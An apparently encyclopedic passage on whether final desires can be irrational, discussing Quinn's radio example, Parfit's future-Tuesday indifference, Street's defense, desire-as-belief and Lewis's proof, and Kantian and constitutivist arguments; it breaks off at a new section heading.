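The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave a more radical example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagined being in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and he sees nothing good in having the radios on. Many philosophers say that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about. On that view he has a final desire that radios be on, and it should give him some reason to turn them on. Quinn thought it clearly gives him none.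 He concluded that desires can make actions rational only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

Quinn's example seems to show that a disposition to act is not enough for a reason. It is less clear that what the man lacks is a judgment about what is good. Suppose he is also pleased when a radio comes on, worries about silent radios in other people's houses, and is disappointed when one turns out to be broken. Now he cares about radios, and it seems more plausible that he has some reason to turn them on, even though he may still have no opinion about whether doing so is good. A Humean can therefore say that Quinn described a compulsion and left out what makes a desire matter to the person who has it.

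Anscombe and Quinn both doubt that a bare urge is the kind of desire that could give someone a reason. Derek Parfit's examples don't depend on this doubt, because they are about people who do or don't want to avoid pain, and everyone understands this desire.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is milder than the ordinary word and allows for degrees. He thinks very few odd desires are irrational in this sense. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many people can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind other noises that are almost the same. Parfit doesn't count these desires as irrational, nor a whim he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a desire that there should be parsley on the moon.

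Even an urge to jump off a precipice may be defensible. Some people who feel it don't want to die but would love to soar through the air, and Parfit says we can rationally envy birds. He thinks the urge may be irrational only in people who want neither to die nor to soar.

He thinks the charge is most plausible against people's attitudes to their own future pains. His main example is a man who cares about the quality of his experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about time, who will suffer, or how much it will hurt, and he knows that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar.

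Suppose that on Monday he has to choose between an agonizing operation on Tuesday and a slightly painful one on Wednesday. We can count the agony as 100 units of pain and the slight pain as 1.

| | Operation on Tuesday | Operation on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pain he will feel | 100 | 1 |
| How much it counts with him on Monday | 0 | 1 |
| How much it counts with him on Tuesday | 100 | 1 |

On Monday, Parfit's man chooses agony on Tuesday over slight pain on another day, because pain on a future Tuesday counts for nothing to him. On Tuesday he will wish he had chosen the slight pain. But his preferences are consistent at each moment, since he always ranks his options by a single sum of the pains that count for him. Parfit objects that the man prefers the worse of two pains because it will be on a Tuesday, and "this is no reason". He isn't objecting that the man changes his mind, as someone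 also does who books a dentist's appointment and cancels it that morning.

Parfit wants to show that a person can have all the facts, think clearly and still want the wrong things. Someone who defends a test like Brandt's might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. If this is true by definition, the defender has already assumed that the indifference is irrational in defining "clearly". If it is a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is correct, and Parfit thinks a complete theory should explain what would be wrong with the man either way.

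Parfit gives two more examples. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, since half of three is less than two. The other man gives generously to anyone in trouble within a mile of his home and hardly cares about people a quarter of a mile beyond that. Many people have milder forms of these attitudes, caring more about the near future or about their own community, and Parfit is willing to suppose that this is rational. His two men differ because their concern drops sharply at a point where the suffering itself is no different.

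### Arbitrary by what standard?

Hubin points out that Parfit was looking for an irrational desire but criticized a pattern of concern instead. The man's indifference to future Tuesdays looks arbitrary because he cares about Wednesdays. If he cared about no future day at all, he would draw no arbitrary line. The fault depends on what else he wants, so the example doesn't fit the definition of an intrinsically irrational desire. Hubin doesn't rely on this point, since he assumes that a Humean would want to defend patterns of concern too.

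His main reply is that nothing is arbitrary except from some point of view. The fact that a pain is mine and not yours may be morally arbitrary, but it matters a great deal if I am trying to look after myself. So Parfit has to say from which point of view Tuesdays make no difference, and then show that reason requires everyone to take that point of view. The man can't explain why he ignores Tuesdays, but other people can't give a further reason for caring about all the days of the week either.

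This demand is fair, though it may be too strong. People who care about Tuesday's pain can at least say that it will hurt as much as Wednesday's, and the man agrees that it will. Only he needs to cite a difference between the two days, because only he treats them differently. But a Humean can ask why final desires that treat similar things differently need an explanation. Parfit's verdict resembles Broome's rule that we must be indifferent between outcomes unless a difference between them justifies a preference, and a Humean will resist both.

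Hubin adds that even if some things really are worth wanting, a person who wants the wrong things might be mistaken rather than irrational. This fits someone who is wrong about the facts, like the man with the petrol. But Parfit thinks that what it is rational for a person to want can differ from what she has reason to want only when she is ignorant or misinformed. The Tuesday man knows how much each operation will hurt, so if he has made a mistake, it can only be about whether the pain is worth avoiding.

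### No wish to avoid agony

Parfit later used a simpler character against the whole view that reasons come from desires. This man knows that some future event would put him in agony. He has thought about it carefully, and he has no desire to avoid it. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If reasons come only from what a person wants, or would want after ideal deliberation, this man has no such reason.
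3. So reasons don't come only from what people want.

The man in Parfit's case doesn't now want to avoid future agony, though Parfit agrees that he will want it to stop when it happens. So the case doesn't require someone to be in agony without wanting it to stop, which may be impossible. The theories Parfit is attacking count only present desires, so the man's later desire doesn't count.

Parfit thinks that a sensation is painful only if the person dislikes it, and that we have no reasons for such dislikes. In his view, the state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, rather than the sensation itself, and everyone has a reason to want not to be in that state. He distinguishes disliking a present sensation from wanting not to be in such a state, because people can want to avoid future pain but can't dislike it yet.

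Michael Smith tries to answer Parfit by appealing to coherence. He thinks that people who care about present agony but not future agony, or who ignore future agony only when it will fall on a Tuesday, have less unified desires than others and would lose this indifference if they deliberated ideally. Parfit replies that we can call these distinctions arbitrary only if we already believe that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less and that its date is not, and that a Humean isn't entitled to either belief.

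Sobel prefers the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. The man will have a reason to escape the agony when he is in it, because he will hate it, so he has a reason to avoid it now. The principle requires only that a person give weight today to what she will care about later, without assuming that pain, or anything else, is worth avoiding.

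The principle needs some restriction, because a kind woman who foresees that she will become cruel doesn't obviously have a reason to prepare instruments of torture for her later self. Sobel sets aside cases like hers, where present values oppose later ones. One can also doubt that a Humean is entitled to the principle, since a man who cares nothing for his future hasn't contradicted himself. Sobel answers that if using the principle means his view can't be called "subjectivism", he would give up the name. All reasons would still come from what people happen to care about at some time.

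If the principle is right, we can criticize the Tuesday man without saying that pain is bad for everyone regardless of what they care about. We can say that on Monday he ignores the fact that he will hate what is happening to him on Tuesday.

### A grass counter and a torturer

The grass counter will never be sorry, so no similar objection applies to him. Rawls used him to test a definition of a person's good, not to show that a desire can be irrational, but other philosophers have found him more troubling. Piper complains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that a Humean can call a desire to count grass or howl at the moon a psychiatric symptom but can't call it irrational, though the two criticisms seem to be connected.

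Counting grass as an occasional hobby is no stranger than an interest in parsley on the moon. People who object to a man preferring it to everything else are objecting to how he ranks it among his concerns. They haven't shown that the desire to count grass would be irrational in anyone who had it.

In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), Allan Gibbard responded to Korsgaard's argument that anyone who reflects coherently on what he values is committed to valuing other people. Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible and whose aims and beliefs are perfectly coherent. He used the example to argue that coherence doesn't guarantee morality. For people who think final desires can be irrational, it also raises the question of whether Caligula's cruelty is a failure of reason or only horrible.

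### Strange or mistaken?

The American philosopher Sharon Street discusses several of these characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), calling them "ideally coherent eccentrics". On her view, what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on what that person values, so a fully coherent eccentric makes no mistake. She argues that we resist this largely because philosophers describe their characters in only a sentence or two. Once we fill in the details and remove every conflict among a character's attitudes, she says, the character no longer seems irrational, though he may seem as alien as a creature from another planet.

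*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, explains how Street does this for the Tuesday man. He may be indifferent to Tuesday's pain only in advance, and begin to mind it at midnight. In that case, he plots on other days to make sure he suffers on Tuesday, then tries on Tuesday to undo the plot, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. So Street also considers a man, whom she calls Indy, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while it is happening. She imagines that something in his species' history has given him a regular cycle of detachment. On Tuesdays he is like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly across hot coals, so Tuesday is a sensible day for him to have a painful operation if he needs one.

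Indy does seem rational, but the post replies that Street has changed the example. Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays as he does on other days. If he lost track of time in a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded the pain. So he prefers to have operations when they won't make him suffer, as most people do. Parfit could accept this too, since on his account a sensation that nobody dislikes isn't bad.

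To find out whether Indy is really indifferent to Tuesdays, the post offers him a choice:

1. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. It will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy picks the second, he cares about suffering whenever it happens, and Street hasn't defended the person Parfit described. If he picks the first, he chooses the worse suffering because of its date, and he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did at the start.

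This is a strong objection to using Indy to defend indifference to Tuesdays. But the person who would pick the first option is hard to imagine fully. If he hates the pain when he knows it is Tuesday, he presumably wants it to stop, and then he is divided against himself again. If he doesn't hate it, he is much like Indy, except that he needs to know the date. He clearly differs from both Indy and the divided person only when someone deceives him about the day, or if he can hate a pain without wanting it to end. It is hard to be confident about what reason requires of someone like this.

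Street's approach is harder to accept for Caligula, because the more vividly we imagine him, the worse he seems. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is to set aside certain linguistic intuitions. Saying that Caligula "has reason" to torture people sounds like giving him permission, but someone who agrees with Street can still say that he is monstrous and that everyone else has excellent reason to stop him. She denies only that he has misunderstood something, and it isn't obvious that our horror at him shows that he has.

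### How far to trust the reaction

One explanation of our reactions to these characters is that we mistake the unfamiliar for the irrational. Some evidence for this is that we excuse familiar desires that seem similarly arbitrary. A football supporter may care intensely about one club and not at all about another because he grew up on one side of a river. The river is about as arbitrary a boundary as a circle drawn a mile from someone's house, but few people think his loyalty is irrational.

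Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Hardly anyone has wanted there to be parsley on the moon, but the desire seems charming. People also criticize some very common attitudes, including their own habit of putting off a small pain until it becomes a large one. Unlike the parsley enthusiast, the Tuesday man will end up in agony, so we may be reacting to our own horror of agony, which we can't easily put aside while we imagine somebody who lacks it.

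Evolution gives this suspicion a more general form. Creatures that avoided injury left more descendants, so we would probably be convinced that pain is bad whether or not it is. Katz (2008) notes that this argument, if it works, could be used against all our beliefs about value, even the belief that suffering is bad. But it is hard for a Humean to limit the argument to beliefs about value. Evolution may also explain why circular preferences strike us as absurd, since an animal that kept swapping one patch of food for another would go hungry. If an evolutionary explanation discredits our intuitions about pain, it seems also to discredit the intuition that inconsistency is irrational. Street might answer that a person who didn't try to be coherent wouldn't count as valuing anything, but, as we have seen, this is hard to show for a single cycle of preferences.

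There is no good reason to ignore these reactions entirely, but they don't show exactly what is wrong. We may pity the grass counter because his life seems wasted and hate Caligula because he is cruel, and both reactions would make sense even if neither man were irrational. Our reaction to Parfit's characters is the best evidence that a final desire can be irrational, because the characters harm only themselves, know exactly what they are doing, and still seem mistaken about what to want.

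But in each of Parfit's cases about a person's own agony, the person will hate the agony when it comes. This is true even of a man Parfit imagines who wants to suffer great future pain purely for its own sake. We could say that he is irrational because pain is worth avoiding, or because he ignores what he will care about, and our reaction to him doesn't favor either explanation. To choose between them, we would need a case of someone who wants something that isn't worth wanting and never cares about anything that counts against it. The grass counter could be such a case. Many people who are sure that the Tuesday man is irrational are much less sure that the grass counter is.

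## Whether desires can be correct or mistaken about value

To say that the grass counter wants the wrong thing is to judge his desire by a standard, much as we judge a belief by whether it is true. Hume thought there could be no such standard because passions represent nothing. Some philosophers disagree, and think there are facts about what is worth wanting that a final desire can be correct or mistaken about.

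### Facts that count for and against wanting

Parfit thinks reasons to want a thing come from facts about that thing. If one ordeal would be more painful than another, that is a reason to prefer the less painful one. He calls these reasons "object-given", and calls a desire contrary to reason if such reasons count against it.

Parfit contrasts this view with theories on which all reasons for acting come from desires. Suppose a woman wants to learn Italian so that she can read Dante. On those theories, her desire to read Dante gives her a reason to take lessons, and she needs no reason for that desire. On Parfit's view, whatever makes Dante worth reading is a reason both to want to read him and to take the lessons. Her desire isn't part of that reason, so she would have it even if she had never wanted to read Dante.

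Parfit has to explain why so many people think that reasons come from desires. He says that people mostly want things that are worth having, so the two kinds of theory usually recommend the same acts. A desire can also affect a person's reasons indirectly. If the grass counter would be miserable away from his lawns, he has a reason to go on counting, but it comes from the misery he would avoid. The theories disagree when someone strongly wants what is hardly worth having. If reasons come from desires, a stronger desire normally gives a stronger reason, whereas Parfit thinks the strength of the reason depends on how worthwhile it would be to get the thing.

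His theory only requires that some ordinary facts, such as the fact that something would hurt, count for or against wanting it. Goodness doesn't have to be a further property that gives people reasons. If a drug is good because it is safe and effective, its safety and effectiveness are the reasons to take it, and its goodness isn't an extra one. He also thinks nobody can explain "counts in favor of" in other terms. That leaves him with little to say to someone like the Tuesday man, who accepts that an operation will hurt and doesn't see why this should matter.

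### How things seem to someone who wants them

Parfit's theory covers reasons for desires but not what a desire is. Many philosophers think that to desire something is for it to seem good in some way, a view they call the guise of the good. If they are right, a desire is mistaken when its object seems good but isn't.

"Seem" can mean different things here. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, distinguishes versions of the view on which a desire is like a belief from versions on which it is like a perception. Both are meant to explain why someone's desire helps us make sense of what she does. Quinn's man with the radios is baffling because he sees nothing good in turning them on. If he enjoyed the smooth motion of the dial, his behavior would be odd but understandable.

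One difficulty is that people seem to want things they think are bad. The philosopher David Velleman gave the example of a Satan who wants what he considers evil. One reply is that desires present their objects as things there is reason to pursue, whether or not they are good, and Satan presumably thinks he has reasons to pursue evil.

This doesn't help with Shaw's example of Tom, who loves chocolate and wants a slice of cake with a thick chocolate coating and rather dry sponge. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure, and tells him so. Tom believes the scientist. The coating was the only thing in the cake's favor, and he now thinks it counts against eating the cake, but he still wants some when he looks at it.

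If Tom's desire were a belief that he had a reason to eat the cake, he would presumably have dropped it. But the desire could still be something like a perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, the cake may keep looking good to Tom.

Infants and animals pose another problem. Shaw imagines Uma, a young girl who wants ice cream at a restaurant. She can't yet think about what justifies what, so she has no beliefs about reasons. Still, her desire seems to make choosing the ice cream sensible, just as an adult's would. Shaw argues that the perceptual version faces the same problem if it requires things to appear to Uma as reasons, because that too would require the concept of a reason.

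Some defenders answer that goodness belongs to how desire represents things, not to what it represents. A child who sees that it is raining doesn't also see that it is *true* that it is raining. Likewise, wanting ice cream could be a way of taking it to be good, without any thought about goodness. Shaw thinks existing versions of this idea don't adequately explain why acting on such desires is rational, and proposes that basic desires, such as hunger and thirst, have the biological function of alerting us to reasons.

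The proposal is plausible for thirst, but the grass counter's critics may have a different standard in mind. Natural selection favors whatever leads to more descendants, which isn't always worth wanting. And if the critics say only that something in him has malfunctioned, they are saying that he is ill, not that his desire is mistaken about value.

### Desire as belief

Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* that wanting something just is believing that you have a reason to bring it about. Such a belief ought to fit the world, but it also disposes a person to change the world. On this view, a desire is false if there is no such reason.

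One of his two main arguments starts from the claim that only desires, together with beliefs about means, move people to act. But when someone believes she has a reason to do something, this belief disposes her to do it. Both claims can be true if the belief is itself a desire.

The other argument is about what makes actions rational. If Linda believes that she has a reason to visit her father, this belief helps make it rational for her to visit him. If Vernon wants a milkshake, his desire seems to help make it rational for him to buy one. It would be puzzling if a mere impulse could do this, but if Vernon's desire is a belief about his reasons, the explanation is the same as in Linda's case.

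The most common objection is that people often believe they have reasons to do what they don't want to do. Gregory discusses Tabatha, who knows she needs to see a dentist but insists she doesn't want to. He points out that when she rings the surgery, she may well say, "I want to see the dentist today." When she denies wanting to go, she may mean only that part of her wants not to.

Archer's *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?* offers a harder case. Sam is a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. A philosophy course convinces him that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it, and he becomes completely sure that he has a reason to stop. He still has no desire to stop and, unlike Tabatha, isn't about to act on his belief.

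Gregory requires only that a belief about reasons *dispose* someone to be motivated, and a disposition may never have any effect. So Gregory could say that Sam has a desire to stop that other things always block. But if nothing Sam does, feels or plans ever reflects this desire, it is hard to see how he has anything more than the belief.

Tom's cake raises the opposite problem, a desire without a belief. Michael Milona, who reviewed *Desire as Belief* for the journal *Mind*, gives a similar example. A woman who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint. The paint reminds her of a strawberry smoothie, and she is strongly drawn to drink it, though she knows it would taste awful and is sure she has no reason to drink it.

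Gregory might say that the woman with the paint has inconsistent beliefs, as people often do. A religious ascetic, for instance, may believe that pleasure is never a reason for anything and also that he has a reason to enjoy this particular fig. But the woman would have to hold contradictory beliefs about a single drink at a single moment, and she doesn't seem that confused.

Gregory might instead deny that she has a desire. He has said that a heroin addict who sees no reason to take the drug has a compulsion or drive. Shaw replies that we shouldn't refuse to call Tom's inclination a desire just because it resists his judgment. If Gregory counts only states that yield to reasons as desires, then it is true by definition that desires yield to reasons.

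His account of animals has a similar problem. He says that their states only approximate human desires, because ours respond far more to reasoning about means. On his view, a dog waiting by the door with its lead in its mouth has only something like its owner's desire for a walk. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept this.

### Wanting against the evidence

Gregory thinks desires respond to evidence too well to be appearances. In one example, someone wants a coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, realizes that it would make her feel sick, and stops wanting it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

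McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how well desires respond to evidence. We treat someone who still wants a thing after hearing the case against it differently from someone who still believes a claim after hearing it disproved. If desires were beliefs, we would be wrong to treat these two people differently.

McCormack defends the perceptual version by pointing out that how good something seems depends on what a person already believes about it. When the coffee drinker remembers the first two cups, the third seems less appealing, and so the evidence changes her desire. Other desires, such as the one for cake, come from feelings that depend less on such beliefs, so evidence may not change them.

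But a Humean can also explain the coffee example. The woman never wanted to feel sick, and she has only corrected her belief about whether the coffee would make her sick. To show that her desires respond to evidence about *value*, we would need a case where her desire changes because she changes her mind about whether something is worth having for its own sake.

### Lewis's proof

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to show that the idea of desires tracking beliefs about goodness conflicts with decision theory. His 1988 article is also called *Desire as Belief*, and he wrote it in defense of Humeanism. He considered the thesis that a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Her credence in a claim is how confident she is of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If V(A) is how much she wants A, C is her credence, and G is the claim that A is good, the thesis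 is:

V(A) = C(G)

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain a simpler proof that Lewis published in 1996. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the equation holds whatever a person's credences are, and so holds after she learns something as well as before.
2. In the version of decision theory that Lewis uses, V(A) depends on how good things are likely to be if A is true. So learning that A is true, and nothing else, leaves V(A) the same.
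3. Learning A changes her credence in G to C(G | A), which is how confident she already was of G on the supposition that A is true.
4. Her desire stays the same and has to match her credence both times, so C(G | A) = C(G). This means that A and G are independent: the truth of A is no evidence about whether A is good.
5. The equation therefore requires A and G to remain independent through every change in what she believes.
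6. Ordinary learning can make them dependent, so the equation fails.

For example, a woman has applied for a job. She thinks she is as likely to get it as not, and that it is as likely to be good as bad, and she sees no connection between the two. Then she learns that the firm gives its bad jobs to anyone who applies. This rules out the possibility that the job is bad and she won't get it, and leaves the other three equally likely.

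| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gets the job and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the job and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the job and it isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the job is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But how much she wants the job depends only on the possibilities where she gets it, and in those it is still as likely to be bad as good. If her desire had a strength of 1/2 before, it still does, so it no longer matches her credence.

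Hájek and Pettit reply that the proof assumes G is the same claim throughout. If "good" means something like "good by my lights", which claim it expresses depends on the person's state of mind. As her credences change, G can change too, and her desire can still match her credence in G. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it made a match too easy to find. Her credence in *some* claim will nearly always match her desire, but we have no reason to think that this claim says that A is objectively good.

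Hájek and Pettit answer that the original thesis connected desires only with beliefs, not with objective goodness. That is fair, but it doesn't give the grass counter's critics the standard they wanted, since they don't think the value of counting varies with his state of mind.

They would do better with Broome's (1991) proposal, in *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. If a good job is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the expected goodness of getting this job is 1/2 both before and after she hears about the firm. Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept the proposal. *Desire Expectation Invariance* also defends it, and uses it to vindicate a form of desire-as-belief that allows for several levels of goodness.

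Gregory's theory also differs from the one Lewis attacked. For Gregory, how much a person wants something depends on how weighty she believes her reason is. If she were certain that she had a very slight reason to eat a biscuit, she would want it only slightly, whereas Lewis's equation would make her want it as much as she could want anything.

### Can a desire be inaccurate without being irrational?

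Allan Hazlett, in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024), agrees that desires can be accurate or inaccurate but doesn't think they are beliefs. He holds that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so a desire is accurate only if its object is good. He thinks desires can be irrational, as beliefs can, and can even amount to knowledge.

This seems to lead to trouble for anyone who becomes convinced that nothing is good. It is irrational to believe something you think isn't true. If it is also irrational to want something you think isn't good, such a person ought to stop caring about everything, including her friends. Gregory (2026), reviewing the book, remarks that some desires might seem all right even if nothing were good.

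Hazlett responds that belief and desire differ here, because it isn't irrational to want what you believe isn't good, even though you are committed to thinking that your desire is inaccurate. So the nihilist can still want breakfast without being irrational.

This also gives a sensible verdict on Tom, who seems more unlucky than irrational. Gregory can't agree, because on his theory someone who wants what she thinks she has no reason to want has contradictory beliefs. Hazlett's answer also makes the comparison with belief less useful to the critics. If a person can knowingly keep an inaccurate desire and still be rational, showing the grass counter that counting has no value wouldn't be enough to make his desire irrational.

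### Ignorance and irrationality

A false belief needn't be irrational, so perhaps a mistaken desire needn't be either. Broome's case of Lois, who doesn't know her fish is contaminated, shows that a person can miss even a decisive reason without being irrational. A twin with exactly the same mind but a safe piece of fish would be just as rational as Lois, though only Lois has a decisive reason not to eat. Rationality could still consist in responding to reasons if only available reasons count, because the twins have the same available reasons. Kiesewetter, in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, defends the view that responding to reasons, properly understood, depends only on the mind. Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, considers defenses of the idea that rationality consists in responding to reasons and finds them unappealing.

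But even if Broome is right about Lois, her case doesn't excuse the Tuesday man. The argument shows that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse a person, and he isn't ignorant of any. He knows exactly how much each operation will hurt, and so does anyone with a mind just like his. If pain is worth avoiding, it is presumably worth avoiding for all of them.

A man who knows how much something will hurt and gives this no weight may not see that the pain is a reason. It is less clear whether failing to see this excuses him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. Her beliefs don't clash, but most epistemologists would say that this belief isn't rational. Few of them still think that rational belief requires only coherence. If desires are similar, the man is irrational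 too, however well his preferences fit together.

But some people who miss a thing's value seem only to lack a capacity. A tone-deaf man may hear every note of a sonata and know what the critics say about it, yet want to leave at the interval. We wouldn't call him irrational. If desires are like perceptions, the grass counter may be like the tone-deaf man, or like someone who sees an illusion.

So the critics of final desires face a problem whether they treat desires as beliefs or as something more like perceptions. It is easy to see how beliefs could be irrational, but the cases of Tom, Uma and the dog suggest that desires aren't beliefs. These cases cause less trouble for the perceptual view, but we don't normally call a perception irrational, as Gregory points out in *Desire as Belief*. Defenders of that view need to explain why desires are different. One possible explanation is that desires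 depend on beliefs in the way McCormack describes.

Gregory's theory doesn't settle the matter either. McCormack notes that when Gregory discusses irrational desires, he has in mind bad reasoning and conflicting attitudes, and doesn't explicitly say that a desire could be irrational apart from its connection to other attitudes. If the grass counter grew up among people he had good reason to trust, and they all told him counting was a fine thing to do, his belief that he has a reason to count could be false but perfectly rational.

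### Where the standard comes from

All these views need facts about value or reasons that don't depend on desire if they are to count some desires as right about value and others as wrong. If counting grass were worth doing just because the man wanted to do it, his desire would automatically be correct, and nobody could ever want the wrong thing. If the value of counting depended instead on his *other* desires, or on what he would want if he knew more, he could be mistaken, but the standard would just be consistency or something like Brandt's test.

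If there were no facts about value, desires could still represent things as good, but they would all be inaccurate, like beliefs about which women in a village are witches. A man who wanted to avoid agony would be making the same mistake as a man who wanted to count blades of grass.

Parfit thinks there are such facts, and that they are "irreducibly normative", so no description of the natural world could replace them. Many Humeans find this hard to believe, and ask how people could find out about them. David Hunter (2026), introducing his book *Sortal Quality*, also doubts that anything is simply good. He thinks things are good or bad as things of their sort, for example as umbrellas or football players, and that desire aims at this kind of goodness.

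It is much easier to believe that there are facts about which umbrellas are good. But a count of the blades of grass in a lawn can also be excellent of its kind, and so can one of Caligula's tortures. Hunter can say that Caligula is a bad person, because he treats the ideal of a good person as a special case of this kind of goodness. He would still need to explain why this makes Caligula's desire a mistake, given that Caligula has no interest in being a good person.

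Even if there are facts about what is worth wanting for its own sake, we would have to find out what they are. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about reasons and still think that close attention to a lawn is worth wanting for its own sake.

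## Whether reasoning can give an agent new final ends

Parfit can criticize the grass counter only by appealing to facts about what is worth wanting. Some philosophers think reasoning can lead people to final ends without such facts. Kantians argue that anyone who acts is already committed to certain ends. Others argue that when people decide what to do with their lives, they reason about ends as well as means.

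### Kant and Korsgaard on humanity

Immanuel Kant thought that every human being has one end by nature, happiness. In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury (2025) describes happiness, as Kant understood it, as a "big end with little ends in it". The little ends are things a person is inclined to want, chosen so that she can achieve them together over her whole life. The moral law then determines which of them she may adopt. A bad person pursues whatever combination of her inclinations she can satisfy, while a good person also leaves out what the law forbids.

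Kant thought there was also an end that doesn't come from inclination. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claims that rational nature is an end in itself, which means that we must respect it and never treat people merely as means. He argues that each of us necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being thinks of himself this way on the same grounds. So my grounds for treating my own rational nature as an end are equally grounds for treating yours as one.

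Korsgaard gives a fuller argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts with someone who has a desire and "backs up" from it to ask whether she should act on it. Korsgaard thinks this person finds the reason she needs in some conception of herself, for example as a mother or a nurse. But she could give up being a nurse, so it needs explaining why she should care what nurses do. Korsgaard answers that without some such conception of herself she would have no reason to do anything, and that she needs one because she is human, whatever her role. So if she takes her role to give her reasons, she must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and act for reasons.

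This last step is doubtful. Roses at a flower show couldn't win prizes without a judge, but the judge needn't think she deserves one herself. Similarly, a nurse could think that nothing would matter to her if she couldn't reflect, yet not value her capacity to reflect for its own sake.

Korsgaard also has to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. She argues that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can, so other people's reasons must be able to count as reasons for me. Gibbard's Caligula seems to be a counterexample, because he can fully understand that his victims have reason to escape and respond by building higher walls.

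### Smith's ideal agent

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that he believes something close to Kant's conclusion but doesn't understand Kant's argument well enough to evaluate it. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, offers a different argument. It starts from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. Toasters are for browning bread, so a good toaster browns it without burning it. There is no such standard for pebbles. Smith thinks there is one for agents. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what she wants, so a good agent knows her world and gets what she wants in it. A person's "ideal counterpart" is the person she would be if she did both as well as possible.

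The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An outcome is good, relative to a person, if her ideal counterpart would want it for its own sake.
2. Whatever supports the belief that an outcome is good in this sense is a reason to want it for its own sake.
3. An ideal agent fully exercises her capacities to know the world and to satisfy her desires, and would still do so if the facts or her desires were different.
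4. If Hume is right, an ideal agent could have a final desire for anything. So she might want, for its own sake, to believe that her son is innocent of a crime.
5. To satisfy this desire, she would have to believe that he is innocent whether or not he is. To know the world, she would have to be sensitive to whether he is. She can't do both.
6. This conflict makes her less coherent, and so less than ideal. A final desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge would remove the conflict if it overrode her desire to believe in her son's innocence, and nothing else would work as well. So an ideal agent has this overriding desire.
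7. To be ideal now, she must also be as she needs to be now in order to be ideal later. So she wants not to interfere with her later use of either capacity, and to do what she can to make sure that she still has both.
8. She doesn't directly control her own later beliefs and desires, just as she doesn't directly control other people's. So it would be arbitrary to care about her own later capacities and not about theirs.
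9. So every ideal agent has overriding final desires to help people have these capacities and not to interfere with their use of them.
10. By steps 1 and 2, everyone has a reason to want these things for their own sake.

Smith interprets helping and interfering broadly. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the movies, and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, interferes with both of her capacities. He gives her a false belief, and because of it she wastes an evening she could have spent doing something else she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless fails to help her develop the capacities she will need.

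If the argument works, we can criticize Hume's man, because destroying the world would destroy everyone's capacity to know or do anything. We can also criticize Caligula, and probably the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, since on Monday he arranges to frustrate a desire he will have on Tuesday. But the grass counter seems to escape criticism, as long as he doesn't put counting before helping people and leaving them free to pursue their own ends. In the 2024 paper, Smith accepts that a person's other final desires are arbitrary, and thinks this allows people to choose how to live.

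Humeans can object to this argument at several points. Smith considers the reply that we should judge agents separately on how much they know and how well they satisfy their desires, even if doing better on one sometimes means doing worse on the other. He rejects it because he thinks a more unified agent is more ideal. But the overriding desire in step 6 doesn't stop the mother from wanting to believe that her son is innocent. If he is guilty, she will know it and her desire will be frustrated, so some conflict remains.

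Steps 7 and 8 seem weaker. A tennis player can be excellent today even if she plans to retire tomorrow, and she wouldn't be a better player if she cared about her opponents' backhands. Smith needs to explain why agents are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that accounts of this kind reach acceptable conclusions only by building values into the idea of a coherent agent, and step 8 seems to do this. The philosopher Michael Bukoski has also called premises of the argument indefensible, though *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against him.

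### A more secure kind of success

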